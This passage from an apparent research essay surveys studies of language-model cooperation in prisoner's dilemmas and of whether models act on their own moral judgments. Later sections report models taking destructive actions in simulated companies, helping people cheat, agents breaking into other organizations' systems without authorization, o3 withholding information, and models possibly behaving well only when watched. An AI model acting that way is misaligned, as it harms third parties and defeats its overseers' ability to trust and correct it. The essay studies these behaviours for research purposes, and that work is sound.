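Other results support the growth step, or at least a version of it about conduct. The broadest comparison is Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. (In single-round prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperate about 37% of the time.)

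| Developer | Comparison | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash → 3 Flash | 8.3% → 28.5% → 56.8% |
| Anthropic | Smaller Haiku models → larger Sonnet and Opus models | 39–40% → 69–72% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Nano → GPT-5 Mini → GPT-5.4 | 1.5% → 6.3% → 48.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini → GPT-4.1 Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 50.3% → 38.5% → 6.3% |

In the first three rows, newer or larger models cooperated more. Affonso suggests that larger models may be better able to represent the cooperative norms in their training text. In the last row, OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, even as they became more capable.

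Some of these comparisons are fairer than others. Affonso had 16 mostly smaller models play against one another and against simple fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The nine larger models played only against the fixed strategies, once in each combination. Claude Opus therefore faced different opponents from Claude Haiku, as did GPT-5.4 from the smaller GPT-5 models, which may explain part of the gap in each case. This problem doesn't affect the rise among Google's Flash models or the fall among OpenAI's small ones, but those two trends contradict each other.

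All 25 models did about equally well in games of pure coordination and strategic reasoning, so they seem to have had similar strategic skill but used it differently. The more cooperative models didn't demand less in bargaining games, so their cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma didn't come from a general tendency to be generous.

The last round of a ten-round game gives better evidence of why a model cooperates, since nobody can punish a defection there. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of opening rounds and in more than half of all rounds up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. This pattern is expected from enlightened self-interest, which favors cooperation only while there is something to gain from it.

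Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10–20% for people. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, or may not reason backward from the end. A simpler explanation may be that Opus played nearly tit for tat, in which the last round is played like any other. Opus cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a defection.

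Model size also made a difference in *The Memory Curse*, but only in some games. With 80 rounds of memory, the larger GPT-OSS-120B always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 21% of the time. In the public goods game, both cooperated in at most about 5% of rounds.

### How easily the rates change

In game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change a player's reasons to cooperate, so they are the same whether the payoffs are 3 and 5 or 300 and 500. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' behavior also stays the same. Each of five models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against itself in five languages, with payoffs multiplied by ten different numbers from 0.01 to 1,000.

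| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok was either the least or the most cooperative of the five, depending on the scale. Its cooperation rate changed by 64 percentage points, nearly as much as the 70-point gap between the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models.

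The researchers also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish. Han and colleagues could not establish why. The game used penalties instead of rewards, which may have confused some models, and a model that misreads the payoffs can cooperate by mistake. The Chinese and Arabic versions made this problem worse by telling the models to maximize a reward.

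We therefore can't treat one cooperation rate as a fixed trait of a model. A difference between two models means more if it persists across many games and wordings. Two research groups observed the drop in cooperation among reasoning models, which makes it more credible than any single percentage.

### Moral advice and hard cases

Language models do well when people judge their moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In another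 study by the same researchers, people also preferred an earlier GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary participants, though the differences were small.

These ratings show what readers like. A reader may prefer advice because it is well organized and polite, or because it tells them what they already believed. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this objection to an earlier experiment, in which people compared GPT-4's moral reasoning with that of university students. It attributes the model's high ratings to the style of its language. Appiah is also just one ethicist writing for a newspaper, so readers' preference for GPT-4o's advice over his doesn't show that GPT-4o understands ethics better than ethicists do.

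*Discerning What Matters* (2025) uses an analogy to distinguish prediction from understanding. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would not be good at mathematics, because it would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller. Similarly, a model can score very well on a set of ethical questions with known answers and still make basic moral errors.

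Cases are therefore a harder test when the model has to work out what matters. When the researchers used familiar moral stories, models generally did better than people without training in ethics. But when they wrote new stories that hid the morally important facts among irrelevant details, several models did worse than those people. Hiding the facts tests something like the ethical sensitivity Railton described. For example, a model may discuss broken promises well but fail to notice one in a long email about travel plans.

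More reasoning doesn't clearly bring models closer to human moral opinion. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 dilemmas, with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the answers more decisive and the justifications more coherent, but it could also move the verdicts further from what most people think. The models' verdicts were especially far from public opinion in dilemmas about sacrificing oneself or harming a relative.

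We can't tell from greater coherence alone whether this is a failure or an improvement. Singer expects reasoning to lead people away from common opinion about distant strangers and animals, so disagreeing with the majority isn't always a mistake.

### Judgment and conduct

Better judgment could in principle come with better conduct. GPT-4o did very well in the comparison with Appiah and also cooperated in 95 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so it doesn't combine good advice with selfish behavior. Cooperation dropped with o1, whose advice Dillion and colleagues did not test. Comparing the two kinds of study therefore can't show that judgment has improved while conduct has not, and researchers need to test both in the same model to find out.

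*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a test of whether a model acts on its own ethical judgments. The test asks a model, as an observer, which action would be right in a situation, then puts the same model in that situation and records what it does. If the model takes an action it called wrong, it has contradicted its own judgment, regardless of whose ethics is correct. Earlier research had found a similar gap for privacy, where models answered questions about privacy norms better than they followed those norms as agents.

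The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between what models know and what they do "widens sharply" when they act on their own. In simulated companies, models that score well on tests of moral judgment have taken destructive actions when their goals conflicted or others put pressure on them. Nils Köbis and colleagues found that models went along with 79–98% of requests to cheat on someone's behalf, while people went along with 42%.

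In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that some of their most capable agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems without authorization during security tests. These incidents show that capability did not prevent the behavior. They don't show that more capable agents behave worse, because less capable agents might have tried the same and failed.

Conduct doesn't always lag behind judgment. Google's models became much more cooperative over three generations, and Mistral-7B changed its behavior after training on a different style of reasoning. The evidence better supports a gap that varies from model to model than a general rule that judgment improves and conduct doesn't.

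### Other explanations

Some of these results may have little to do with capability. The simplest alternative explanation is short horizons, since a model scores higher by defecting in a single-round game or in the last round of ten. This explains much of what Li and Shirado found, as well as the behavior of Gemini 3 Pro. But it can't explain why cooperation collapsed in games with a 99% chance of another round, or why o3 withheld information when it had nothing to gain.

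Models may also be imitating textbooks, many of which explain that a rational player defects in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, copies that gradually stopped contributing were much more likely to justify their choices by citing the game's equilibrium, in which nobody contributes. A reasoning model might reproduce the textbook answer more reliably without having the goal of earning points.

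However, the models Han and colleagues tested changed their play when all the payoffs were multiplied by 100. A model that simply applied the textbook wouldn't do that, so imitation is at most part of the explanation. Imitation also poorly explains o3's talk of bargaining chips, since no textbook recommends bargaining over something that everyone can give away without losing anything.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Li and Shirado told every model that it was taking part in a study. Defecting in an experiment hurts nobody, and people do things in games, such as bankrupting a friend in Monopoly, that they would never do in real life. A model could treat these experiments as games too, and behave better where someone could get hurt. Or it could behave well only because researchers might be watching. These studies did not measure whether models recognized the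 test, so we can't tell how much either effect matters.

The developer's training is probably the most important alternative explanation. In Affonso's data, knowing who made a model helps predict its cooperation more than knowing its size, generation or reasoning ability. *Principled Under Pressure* likewise attributes whether models act on their own moral judgment to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from text.

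Li and Shirado offer a possible explanation. Developers reward models for answers that people like, which may make a model's immediate response generous. The techniques behind reasoning models draw partly on programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and may make those models more competitive. This explanation is speculative, and the first half doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3, which rarely cooperated even without reasoning.

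If training is the main cause, a developer could make a capable model either cooperative or selfish, which would fit the orthogonality thesis. But developers usually change a model's capability and its other training at the same time, so comparing released models can't fully separate their effects. A better experiment would give models of very different capability exactly the same later training and compare how they behave, but none of these studies did that.
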